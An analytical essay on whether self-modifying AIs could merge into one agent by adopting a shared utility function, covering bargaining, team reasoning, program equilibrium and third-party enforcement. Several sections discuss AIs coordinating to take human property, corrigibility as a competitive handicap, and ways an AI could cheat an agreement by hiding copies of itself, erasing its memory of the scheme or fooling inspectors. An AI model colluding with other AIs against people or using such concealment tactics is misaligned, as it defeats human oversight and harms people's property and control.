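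The assumptions about beliefs matter because a party might fear that being willing to soften a conflict will encourage the other to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants each party's demands to be the same whether or not the other joins in. The parties may also prefer different improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat choosing an improvement as another bargaining problem, and find that payments tend to make it harder because they give the parties more ways to divide the gain.

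### Whether bargaining or enforcement is harder

In the forum discussion of Dai's 2019 post, Dai gave academia as one example of weak enforcement. Researchers chase publications instead of important problems because a deal to reward publications is easier to enforce than a deal to reward importance. Dai also suggested that AIs able to inspect their own utility functions could feed them into a formal bargaining solution. That would spare them some haggling, but they would still have to choose a solution and a disagreement point, and B could have rewritten its utility function beforehand.

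The participant who thought bargaining was the harder half answered Dai with the examples of two children fighting over a toy, a couple arguing about the dishes, and war. War is a useful test because a failure in either half can cause it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose a war over the 100 units would destroy 20 of them and leave the rest to the winner, and A would win with probability 0.6. A expects 48 units from the war. B expects a utility of 3.58, the same as it would get from about 12.8 units for certain. Any split that gives A between 48 and 87 units is therefore better for both than war.

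According to Fearon, rational states fail to find such a settlement for essentially two reasons. One is that they have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. If A and B each believe they would win with probability 0.9, A will demand at least 72 units and B at least 64.8, so no split satisfies both. The other reason is that they cannot credibly promise to keep the deal, as in Dai's example of the ten-sided die. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem rather than a third reason. The parties could draw lots for the prize if they could rely on the loser to accept the result.

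AIs might solve the information problem by showing each other their capabilities, but revealing a secret weapon can make it useless. One participant in a related discussion proposed that when agent A claims a secret advantage, agent B build a successor visibly bound to give A a larger share if the advantage proves real. Another objected that A weakens its advantage just by mentioning it, and that B would have to expose its own secrets to prove the successor was bound. A neutral inspector could see both sides' secrets, but the parties would have to trust it before they had a deal.

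Better enforcement would remove Fearon's second cause of war, and the bargaining solutions and safe improvements all depend on it. But it does not settle who gets what, and one kind makes bargaining more dangerous. A contract that binds A and B only if both sign it lets them keep a deal, but if each can bind itself alone, each can lock in a demand before hearing the other's. A self-modifying AI may well be able to bind itself alone before it can make a joint contract, since it can rewrite itself without anyone's consent, while a joint contract has to wait until each party can check the other.

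## Whether minds that share a utility function are one agent

Suppose that, after bargaining, both parties have honestly adopted the same combined utility function. Dai expected them to do as well from then on as a merged mind would. They no longer have any reason to fight or cheat, but they are still two minds, and neither can choose the other's actions.

### Coordinating without conflict

Two minds that share a utility function can still fail to coordinate as a single agent would. Suppose they both score 1 if they go to the same place and 0 if they don't. There are two equally good places, and they can't communicate. If each picks at random, they meet half the time. A merged mind with two bodies would always succeed, because it could send both to the same place.

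Running the same program may not help either. Two copies with identical inputs will make the same choice, but if they arrive from opposite sides and each goes to the place on its left, they will miss each other every time.

The problem remains even when one option is plainly better. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. In experiments nearly everyone chooses high. But Gold and Sugden (2007) explain in *Theories of Team Agency* that this choice does not follow from the players being rational and knowing that they both are. A rational player chooses high if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do so, and low if it thinks this is less likely, but rationality alone does not determine what it should expect the other to choose.

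Gold and Colman (2018) argue in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that a player who knows nothing about the other cannot consistently justify choosing high by assuming even odds. That assumption makes high worth 1 on average and low worth 0.5. But the other player, they argue, can follow the same reasoning and will therefore choose high for certain, which contradicts the even odds.

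Gold and Colman also consider players who care about each other, so that each maximises a weighted average of both payoffs. Dai's minds make this change to themselves. It has no effect in Hi-Lo, because the two players' payoffs are equal in every outcome and any weighted average of them equals the original payoff.

In other games, adopting a shared utility function helps but doesn't solve the problem. In one version of the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 9 each if they hunt a stag together and 7 each if they both chase hares. If only one goes after the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A selfish hunter should go after the stag only if it is more than 7/8 sure that the other will. If both adopt the equally weighted average, hunting the stag together scores 9, both chasing hares scores 7, and splitting up scores 4, so the threshold falls to 3/8. But if each expects the other to chase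 hares, both still will. Similarly, in the earlier prisoner's dilemma in which a lone cooperator loses 4, two players who have both adopted the sum can remain stuck in mutual defection because each expects it.

Sharing a utility function also makes promises more believable. Gold and Colman describe Robert Aumann's argument that promises are uninformative in the original Stag Hunt. A selfish hunter who plans to chase hares gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 otherwise, so selfish hunters will promise to hunt the stag whatever they intend. Once both hunters maximise their average payoff, one who plans to chase hares scores 4 if the other hunts the stag and 7 otherwise, and so has a reason to tell the truth.

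Gold, Colman and Sugden favour a solution called team reasoning. Each player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?", finds the best combination of actions and does its part. In Hi-Lo that means choosing high. Each player must know that the other reasons this way, know that the other knows it, and so on. There must also be a single best combination, so team reasoning alone can't choose between the two meeting places. According to Sugden, Gauthier argued in 1975 that ordinary individual rationality is enough for players to coordinate in such games.

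Self-modifying minds can write team reasoning into their agreement even if philosophers haven't settled this question. They can also include a rule for breaking ties, such as going to the more northerly place. But they would then share a decision procedure as well as a utility function.

### Teams with separate information

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of groups whose members all want the same thing, in order to study organisations. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. The theory deals with who should know what, who should decide what, and which rules the members should follow.

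For example, two minds on opposite sides of a mountain can each send a truck to a joint project. The sky on each side is clear half the time, independently of the other side. If both send trucks and both sides are clear, the team gains 10. If both send trucks in any other weather, the team loses 6. If only one sends a truck, the team loses 4. The table gives the team's expected score when it follows the best rule given what its members know.

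| What the minds know | Best rule | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own weather | Send a truck if your side is clear | 0.5 |
| A has also told B its weather | A goes if its side is clear, B only if both are | 1.5 |
| Both know the weather on both sides | Go only if both sides are clear | 2.5 |

A merged mind that could see both sides would score 2.5. The separate minds would score the same if sending messages didn't lower their score. Each message adds only 1, so they should stay silent if sending it would subtract more than 1.

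Later work applied the theory to larger organisations. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, studied a manager who divides resources among many processes, each with its own local manager, and compared arrangements that give the managers different amounts of information. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, compared messages about prices with messages about demand when the team must act before its members finish exchanging them.

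Dai and Hanson also disagreed about how much information matters. Hanson said that agents with perfectly matched values could still coordinate badly. This puzzled Dai, because most of the difficulty of coordinating in practice seemed to come from differences in values. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* supports Hanson. For example, people who make doilies and people who would buy them are not in conflict, but they have trouble finding each other, and they still would if they shared a utility function.

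### The cost of planning for several agents

Separate minds may also need far more computation than a single mind to find a good plan. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies agents that share one reward function but each see only part of a changing world. A planner must give each agent a rule that assigns an action to every series of observations the agent might make.

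The proof uses a tiling puzzle. A random process picks two squares on a large grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent chooses a tile for its own square without seeing the other's. The agents lose a point if they choose different tiles for the same square, or tiles that do not fit together for neighbouring squares. To be sure of never losing a point, they must agree beforehand on a way to tile the entire grid. Twenty coin flips are enough to pick one square out of more than a million, so a puzzle with a short description can require an enormous plan. A merged mind would see both squares and only have to find two tiles that fit each other.

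Computer scientists sort such problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. Problems in the class P can be solved in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Problems in PSPACE need a moderate amount of memory, but known methods for the hardest ones take exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues note that a fast general method for the hardest problems in NEXP is provably impossible. They expect any method to take doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

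*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) added communication to the model. The team members all have the same utility function and no private goals, as Dai's minds would. The table shows how hard it is to find the best plan.

| What the agents see | One agent, or several with free communication | Several without communication |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the whole situation | P | P |
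| They see all of it only by pooling their observations | P | NEXP |
| Some of it stays hidden even then | PSPACE | NEXP |

Communication is "free" if messages carry no penalty and arrive instantly and without errors. Pynadath and Tambe prove that it is then optimal for every member of the team to report everything it sees. With full reporting, planning for the team is the same problem as planning for one agent.

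These results concern the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, use the example of two robots that are trying to meet on a grid but can't see each other and sometimes fail to move. They identify easier kinds of problem, including some solvable in polynomial time. In the simplest, neither agent affects what the other does or sees, and the team's reward is the sum of separate rewards, so each agent can plan alone. But they also cite a proof that, in general, finding even an approximately optimal plan is as hard as finding an optimal one.

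### Distance and drift

A merged mind avoids these problems only if its parts can communicate quickly and easily. If it has machines on Earth and Mars, a signal between them takes about 3 to 22 minutes. A processor that performs a billion steps a second performs 180 billion in 3 minutes. The two halves must often act before they hear from each other, so they are also a team.

Dai's "just as well" is therefore close to right when separate minds have very fast links, so they can pool what they know and act as one, or when a merged mind is spread over such great distances that it has to act as several. It is weakest when merging would let the parties bring their machinery together but mutual modification would leave it apart.

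Even then, a merger has drawbacks. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay comparing one very capable AI with a group of AIs that can do the same work, argues that the group can reorganise itself more easily when it finds a better way to share information. It also argues that the parts of the single AI work together more efficiently, because one training process fitted them to each other. By the same reasoning, a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. Members of the essay's groups may have different goals, so some of its other comparisons don't apply to minds that share a utility function.

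The utility functions of separate minds may also diverge. The goal-preservation argument implies that the minds will not choose to change the combined function for its own sake, but errors could still change it. Suppose each of 100 minds has an independent 1% chance per year of such an error. The chance that at least one of them has an error in a given year is 63%, compared with 1% for an equally reliable merged mind.

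If the 100 minds have equal resources, though, the expected loss is the same in both cases, with an average of 1% of the total falling under the wrong goals each year. The difference is that the merged mind would lose everything at once, with nobody left to correct it, whereas the other 99 minds could repair or restrain a faulty one. To do that they would have to keep inspecting each other, which brings back something like the agency costs that merging was supposed to remove. And if all the minds run the same program, one flaw may affect them all, so they lose much of the protection of being separate.

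### Ways of counting agents

In one forum discussion, a participant argued that two AIs able to communicate are already indistinguishable from one AI with a different utility function, because some single AI would choose whatever strategy the two would choose together. The participant concluded that there is no meaningful way to count AIs.

Any two agents can be described as one agent with some utility function, because any behaviour is optimal by some utility function, but this doesn't show that they act on a combination of their own utilities. No weighted sum of the players' utilities ranks mutual defection first in the prisoner's dilemma, because both would do better by cooperating. A pair therefore behaves like one agent with a combined function only if it reaches Pareto optimal outcomes. If the AIs sign a contract to avoid wasteful conflict, as the participant assumed, the contract and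 whatever enforces it make them resemble one agent.

A reader of *AGIs as collectives* also doubted that a sharp line separates one AI from many, and compared it to the line between planets and lumps of ice. The reader suggested two tests. The first is whether the parts have different final goals, so that game theory describes their dealings. For example, one part might randomise its actions to stop another from predicting them. The second is whether two sets of computers both still pursue goals after every cable between them is cut. Minds that have adopted a combined utility function are one agent by the first test and several by the second.

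Gold and Sugden would judge whether the minds are one agent by how they reason. In their account, a mind cannot reason as an individual agent and as part of a larger agent at the same time. Two minds that share a utility function but still ask "What should I do, given what the other will probably do?" are separate agents, and may both choose low in Hi-Lo. This distinction is the most useful one for Dai's claim because it affects how well the minds do.

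### Whether agents that can merge need law

In *Prefer Law To Values*, the post that Dai was answering in 2019, Hanson compares living with robots to choosing a country to move to. Most people would look for prosperity and little theft or violence before checking how the inhabitants answered a survey about their values. Once robots are far more capable than people, the choice is like picking a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to sell, so it matters most that their neighbours respect property.

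*Might law save us from uncaring AI* raises the objection that powerful AIs gain by taking a human's property if its value to them, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the human would produce with it. Suppose some land is worth 100 to the AIs, its owner would produce 10 with it, and stealing it would cost them 50. The AIs gain 50 by taking the land and at most 10 by leaving it, so they take it. But if they rely on the same law to protect their property from each other, stealing also weakens that law. If the damage would cost them another 60, they leave the land alone.

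If the robots can merge their utility functions, as Dai supposed in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, they don't need the law to deal with one another. They then avoid the extra cost of 60, so they take the land. Dai concluded that if AIs have this ability, trying to preserve human legal institutions for the AI era would probably be futile.

The argument is strongest if all the robots have joined. If several groups remain, they still need some way to settle their disputes, and human property may still benefit from it. A participant in a later discussion argued that the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree and will grow gradually. On this view, humans will hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than people are, and law will survive because even the powerful usually lose less under law than in war. Another participant replied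 that sufficiently advanced AIs could still eventually act as one agent, even if the ability grows gradually. The first participant answered that people would see the concentration of power coming and could pull back if the downsides looked too great.

That answer depends on people noticing in time and being able to act together. A reader of Hanson's post made the related point that law can keep the peace only if it includes effective ways to prevent centralised power. A group of minds with one utility function is a form of centralised power, even if each member legally owns its own property.

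In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson also argues that contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties would be easier and safer than proving that an AI and all its successors will keep certain values. He points to many historical precedents for such contracts. Dai's proposal needs something closer to a proof that values will be kept.

### Agents that humans can change

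Dai also argued in 2019 that corrigible AIs may be unable to merge with AIs that are not corrigible. The non-corrigible AI would permanently adopt the combined utility function, but the corrigible AI's owners could still change its goals. If the chance of that were 5% each year, the corrigible AI would have only about a 60% chance of still having the combined function after ten years.

Building a joint successor raises the same problem. If the corrigible AI's owners can alter the successor, they also gain power over the partner's share of the bargain. If they can't, the AI has helped to remove its resources from their control, which its designers meant to prevent.

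Dai's wording allows for AIs that are corrigible in the same way, such as two that answer to the same people. The owners could also join the agreement and promise not to interfere. But they can't rewrite themselves to keep that promise, so the partner would have to rely on ordinary contracts and institutions.

This problem made Dai pessimistic about some approaches to AI safety. One reader questioned whether cooperation always brings a competitive advantage, since in evolution an organism that takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing can do better than those that cooperate. Dai answered that the argument was about cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual.

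The size of the disadvantage also matters. A corrigible AI can still trade, so it loses only the extra gains that a full agreement would bring. If it starts with the same resources as a rival and this loss puts it half a percent further behind each year, it will have about 61% of the rival's resources after a century, but less than 1% after a thousand years.

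## How the agreement is enforced

Two minds get the benefits of sharing a utility function only if both actually adopt it. A party can cheat before the change by delaying, during it by letting the other change alone, or afterwards by returning to its old goals or leaving behind something that still pursues them. The payoffs below are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

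### Three chances to cheat

Suppose A and B have agreed to rewrite themselves to maximise the sum of their utilities, which would give each of them 3. A is ready, but B asks for more time, which it may be using to look for a better partner. If B has a 30% chance of finding one that offers it 5, waiting gives B 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6 on average. A gets 1 if B leaves, so A's average falls to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4. B hasn't broken any promise, and A can't easily tell whether B is stalling or has a real technical problem.

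If A rewrites itself first, B can leave itself unchanged and exploit A. They could try to change at the same moment, but neither can be sure the other has changed until it has changed itself.

Moving in small steps reduces this risk in some agreements. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies players who can commit, before a game starts, to pay each other if certain outcomes occur. If A and B each promise to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating, the payments cancel out when both cooperate. A lone defector pays the other player and keeps only 2.5, so each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

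However, unlimited promises can backfire. In a game of Chicken, the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. The first driver will then never swerve, so the second has to. Geffner and colleagues therefore cap the promises in each round and let the process continue only while everyone agrees. They prove that, apart from a few degenerate cases, players can then move from an equilibrium to any outcome that maximizes total utility and is better for all of them. In one example, a joint project is worth 10 to one player and −3 to the other. The first player promises one more unit in each of six rounds, until the project is worth 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, they drop the project and both get 0.

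Goals are harder to change in small steps. Suppose each party gradually raises the weight it gives to the other's utility from 0 to 1. While both weights are below 1/4, both parties defect. If A reaches 0.3 while B is at 0.2, A cooperates, because by its new weights it scores 1.5 by cooperating with a defector and 1.3 by defecting. B still defects, and A loses as much as if it had changed completely. The parties would do better to transfer their assets gradually, each putting a hundredth at a time under the control of a rewritten copy of itself. B could then gain little by stopping at any one step, as long as it can't use the assets it still holds to exploit the ones A has handed over.

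### When the new goals protect themselves

The agreement is safer once both parties have actually changed their goals. The goal-preservation argument implies that neither will then want to change back. If somebody offers the new B its old goals and a chance to exploit A, B will refuse because accepting would lower the sum from 6 to 5. An ordinary contract lacks this protection, since traders who have signed one may still want to break it whenever doing so would benefit them.

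But the new goals bind only the mind that has them. Before changing, B could hide a copy of itself, leave assets with a subordinate that keeps the old goals, or set a timer to restore its own old goals later. The new B would oppose these schemes because they lower the sum, and it would tell A about any it remembered. So a dishonest B must erase its memory of the scheme as part of the change, which may not be difficult for a mind that can edit itself.

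The change also makes A less willing to punish defection. If a hidden copy of B takes over and defects, the sum of their payoffs is 5 when A cooperates and 2 when A defects in return, so A will retaliate only if it expects this to improve the copy's later behaviour. The parties could write the combined function so that B's utility stops counting if B cheats, or they could leave the punishment to an agent whose goals have not changed.

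### Programs that respond to each other

Game theorists have studied commitments that take effect only if the other side makes them too. Agents choosing whether to rewrite their utility functions or only pretend to have the same payoffs as players in a prisoner's dilemma, so "cooperate" in these models can stand for going through with the rewrite.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which two players, A and B, each submit a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, so each player gets a payoff of 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching programs, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. Two programs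 that always defect are also in equilibrium, so access to each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a divorce in which each spouse can hire a lawyer or do without one. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses hire one, each gets a payoff of 3.

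The lawyers respond to each other's type, not each other's moves, which avoids contradictions. If A's rule were to match B's move and B's rule were to do the opposite of A's, no pair of moves would satisfy both.

Kalai and colleagues also show how two players can hold a lottery without an outsider to run it. Each player names a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If both name the same plan, they add their numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick an outcome. Otherwise, both play their fallback moves. The paperclip AI and the staple AI could toss their coin this way. If they submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, and they make paperclips because 0.3 is below one half. Neither AI can bias the result if the other chooses its number at random.

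Lotteries matter most when only one player can have the prize. In another game, both players get 2 if they both fight and 0 if they both give way. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Players who randomise separately, with the same odds, can expect at most 3.125 each, compared with 5 each under a joint lottery.

A weakness of Tennenholtz's program is that two players' programs defect against each other if they differ by even a single space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because FairBot can't prove that the program will cooperate. But when two FairBots meet, each one's decision seems to depend on the other's.

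Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Call the statement that both cooperate S. If S has a proof, both FairBots will find it and cooperate, so S will be true. The logical system they use can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A proof of S therefore exists, and both FairBots find it. The argument also works for programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. The programs can have different text and even use different logical systems.

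FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. In this game, a mind that has adopted the plain sum cooperates with everyone, so PrudentBot would exploit it. This is a reason for the agents to use such a program to decide whether to rewrite themselves, so that neither adopts the sum without proof that the other will.

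Proofs may be impossible to find if the other program is a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that simulates its opponent instead of searching for a proof. It usually copies the opponent's move in the simulation, but with a small probability it cooperates immediately, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. If this probability is 5%, the chain ends after 19 simulations on average, and both programs always cooperate. A program that always defects against this one gets a payoff of 5 in 5% of cases and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2.

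With three or more players, each simulation can start several others and the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by letting all the programs read the same random sequence, which determines how deep the simulations go. These programs can reach any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared randomness, simulation cannot produce all the outcomes that comparing the programs' texts can.

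### Dai's construction service

In all these models, the players choose programs to move for them. Dai proposed another kind of game after a reader of the 2009 post asked for a version of the joint machine simple enough to program. Each player submits a program to a "joint secure construction service", which builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. The players then decide whether to hand their resources to a machine, which makes all the moves of any player that does so. The machines and any players that kept their resources then play the prisoner's dilemma.

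Suppose A and B submit the same program, which cooperates if both have handed over their resources and defects otherwise. If both hand them over, the machine cooperates for each of them and each gets 3. If only A does, the machine defects for A, and B's best reply is to defect too, so each gets 1, the same as without an agreement.

If B submits a different program, the service builds two machines, and A's machine defects because it detects that B has not joined the agreement. A therefore risks nothing by going first, whereas in a plain mutual modification the party that goes first can end up with a payoff of 0.

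The game represents a merger, in which the minds hand over their assets, rather than a mutual modification, in which they keep them. The model also assumes that players hand over everything or nothing. If B secretly keeps a tenth of its resources, the machine will cooperate as if B had joined completely.

The table compares what the models require.

| How the players commit | What each side must know about the other | Main weakness |
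|---|---|---|
| Comparing texts | The exact text of its program | Rejects a program that behaves the same but has a different text |
| Hiring lawyers | The type of lawyer it has hired | Somebody has to supply the lawyers |
| Proving cooperation | Its program, in a form that allows proofs | Some programs are too complicated for useful proofs |
| Simulating | Its program, in a form that can run | Groups of three or more may need shared randomness |
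| Using the construction service | What it has built and handed over | Cannot detect resources that a player keeps back |

All five also assume that the program on display is the one that will run, and finding that out is a separate problem.

### How much the players must see

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when players see only part of each other's programs. It proves that if both players can switch to a program that makes any move they like without the other seeing a difference, the only stable outcomes in which each player picks a single program are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both therefore defect. Tests alone leave this kind of gap, because if B knows which situations A will test, B can behave well in those and do as it likes in the others.

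They also ran experiments with eight programs, using a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs. They measured transparency by how much of a player's uncertainty about its opponent's program a signal removed. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it faced a suitable opponent. When the required confidence was 80%, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the programs, but the sudden jump means a small loss of transparency could end cooperation.

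*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with visible numbers. Each player's chance of cooperating depends on its own number and, to a varying degree, on the other player's. Each player repeatedly adjusts its number to raise its own payoff. Suppose two players, A and B, both start with a 50% chance of cooperating. With the payoffs used here, a small increase in A's chance of cooperating lowers A's payoff by 1.5 per unit of probability, while the same increase in B's chance raises A's payoff by 3.5. A therefore moves towards cooperation if its number affects B's chance of cooperating more than 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, as strongly as it affects A's own.

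This result describes only the direction in which the players start to move. When Todorov and colleagues had players start with no response to each other and learn how strongly to respond, the players did not reliably learn to cooperate. Selfish learning can therefore keep players responding to each other if they already do, but someone may have to make them responsive first.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), two copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play a repeated game. In each of ten rounds, they wrote their programs after reading the one their opponent had used in the previous round. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception and some to deceive where it helped. Only the copies told to deceive wrote code that disguised what their programs would do, and they did not do much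 better than their opponents. All the copies could rewrite their programs each round, so the program an opponent had read could already be out of date. Parties to a permanent agreement would have to rule out such later changes.

### What the third party does

Several of these models already include a third party. Tennenholtz's computer runs the programs the players submit, and Dai's service builds the machines they ask for. In the 2008 message, Dai left open how a trusted third party would help with a real agreement. It could hold the parties' assets until both have modified themselves, inspect the parties, and punish cheating.

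If A and B both deposit their assets before they rewrite themselves, B can't exploit A halfway through because it has no assets to use. Delay also hurts B as much as A, since neither gets its assets back until both have changed. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a one-sided arrangement of this kind. An AI helps to make future AIs safe, and in return the developer donates to a foundation that serves the AI's interests. Most of the money stays in escrow until people can judge whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

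The third party can also inspect each party for hidden copies before releasing its assets. Inspection and punishment can partly replace each other. Suppose B deposits a bond and only pretends to rewrite itself. It gets 5 from exploiting A, but the third party discovers the fraud with probability *p* and takes the bond. B would get 3 by adopting the shared function honestly, so pretending leaves it worse off on average if the bond is larger than 2/*p*. If the third party catches half of all cheats, a bond of just over 4 is enough. If it catches one in ten, the bond has to exceed 20, which may be more than B owns.

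Somebody must also decide what happens to a forfeited bond. If A receives it, A has a reason to frame B, and if the third party keeps it, the third party has a reason to rule against B. Destroying the bond removes both incentives but leaves A without compensation.

### In every exchange or only in a dispute

The third party can take part in every exchange or wait until somebody complains. Computer scientists have studied this choice for contract signing, where two parties want to exchange digital signatures so that either both get a signed contract or neither does. *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, by Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, states that no two-party procedure with a fixed number of steps can guarantee this. Sending both signatures to a third party makes the problem trivial, but the third party may become a bottleneck, charge fees and learn private information.

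In "optimistic" procedures, the parties exchange signatures directly and call the third party only if something goes wrong. Chadha and colleagues prove a limit on optimistic procedures that are fair and let each party avoid waiting forever. If one party prefers to wait for the other before calling the third party, then at some point the other can decide alone whether the contract takes effect.

In one example, a stockbroker offers to sell shares at a certain price. The buyer accepts and sets the money aside. The buyer could call the third party immediately but waits, to save trouble and expense. Meanwhile the broker looks for someone who will sell the shares for less. If the broker finds one, the sale goes ahead at a profit. If not, the broker falsely tells the third party that the buyer never answered, and cancels.

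In the earlier example, B gained the same advantage by stalling. If the third party acts only in disputes, A should call it as soon as B is late, even though this is costly and B may have a good excuse. In ordinary trades, leaving the third party out may save enough to justify an occasional loss. An agreement to change goals permanently happens once and puts everything at stake, so the agents have more reason to involve the third party from the start.

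### What makes the third party trustworthy

Szabo (2001) argues in *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* that a designer who assumes a trusted third party introduces a weakness that something else must then repair. In Dai's agreement, the first weakness is the third party's own interests. If A and B each deposit 100 units with it, it can gain 200 by keeping them. A and B could require the owner's consent for any transfer, so that the third party could block a release but couldn't spend the assets. It could still demand payment for releasing them.

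The third party may also want the agreement to fail, because A and B together may be stronger than it is, or may stop buying services it used to sell to each of them. A false report that B has cheated would keep them apart.

Bribery is a danger even if the third party has no stake in the outcome. B gains 2 by cheating successfully, so it will pay up to 2 for a false certificate. Suppose the third party expects to certify 100 more agreements at a profit of 0.05 each, and would lose all of that business if anyone exposed a lie. If the chance of exposure is 30%, lying costs it 1.5 on average, so it will accept a bribe of 1.8. If the chance is 50%, lying costs it 2.5, which is more than B will offer. Reputation therefore works best when each agreement is small compared with the third party's future business, so it is a weak safeguard for an agreement that covers most of what everybody owns. A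 would lose 3 from a false certificate, so it could outbid B, but the third party would then be making money from its ability to lie.

Regulators sometimes come to serve the firms they regulate, because they depend on those firms for information, money or future jobs. A self-modifying agent such as B could go further than these firms by offering to form a combined utility function with the third party, leaving A out. If the third party accepted, it would want B to succeed and would not need a bribe. A therefore has to make sure that the third party's goals stay the same, which is as hard as making sure that B's do.

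Appointing a second outsider to watch the third party raises the same questions about the second outsider. A and B can do some of the watching themselves, because each has a reason to expose favouritism towards the other. This check fails if the cheated party can't see the evidence, because the favoured party will keep quiet. A and B could instead build the third party together, as a machine whose only goal is to carry out the agreement, and watch each other while they build it. But if they can build such a machine, they could also merge by building a joint successor.

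## What must be verified, and whether it can be

Whoever does the inspecting, A has to know four things about B before it can safely rewrite itself:

1. B's machine is running the program that B has shown to A.
2. That program pursues the combined utility function.
3. It will go on doing so.
4. B has kept no copy of its old self, and no assets, outside the agreement.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. Suppose B used to want only statues and has agreed to value trees and statues equally. B's machine may be running exactly the program B showed to A, but that program may count marble statues double somewhere in its several million lines of code. If the program does value both equally, it may also contain a timer that restores B's old goal in ten years. If nothing can ever change the program's goal, B may still have left a copy of its old self on another machine, in control of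 a marble quarry.

### Watching a mind being built

Dai noted that an existing mind is harder to check than one under construction. Which program B runs is a physical fact, so A could in principle discover it by probing B's processor and copying its memory. But B has had time to prepare, and the memory A copies could belong to a decoy while the real B runs on a different processor.

If A and B build a machine together, they can start with an empty room and parts that both have checked. In a later forum discussion, one participant added that they can do this on neutral ground, where neither has more control over the surroundings or has to let a rival into its own facilities. But if B's factory made the chips, A still has to check them for extra circuits, and may need to watch the factory too.

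In 2009, Dai called this way of building a machine "secure joint construction". Freeman's method of proving one's source code relies on the same technology, so it removes much of the disadvantage that Dai had seen in mutual modification a year earlier. A and B can each rebuild themselves with the combined function while the other watches. But each must accept being replaced and be able to watch the other. A reader of the 2009 post pointed out that this might be impossible for minds that are far apart, since even light takes time to travel between them.

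Joint construction shows what program the new machine is running, but it does not address the separate problem of hidden copies. A participant in the later discussion thought that it therefore only moves the problem, since B can help build an honest successor while secretly building a disloyal one elsewhere.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A may have read every line of B's program and still not know what it will do. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given behavioral property, such as never defecting. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

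No test can always tell whether a program will ever defect. If one existed, it could also tell whether any program P eventually finishes. We could write a new program that runs P one step at a time, cooperates in every round while P is running, and defects as soon as P finishes. Testing the new program for defection would then reveal whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

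But A doesn't need a test that works for every program. It can refuse to deal with any program it can't verify as safe. A will reject many honest programs this way, but an honest B that wants the agreement can write another one that A can check. For instance, a program that contains no instruction to defect, and can't add one, never defects. Programs simple enough to check may be less capable, however.

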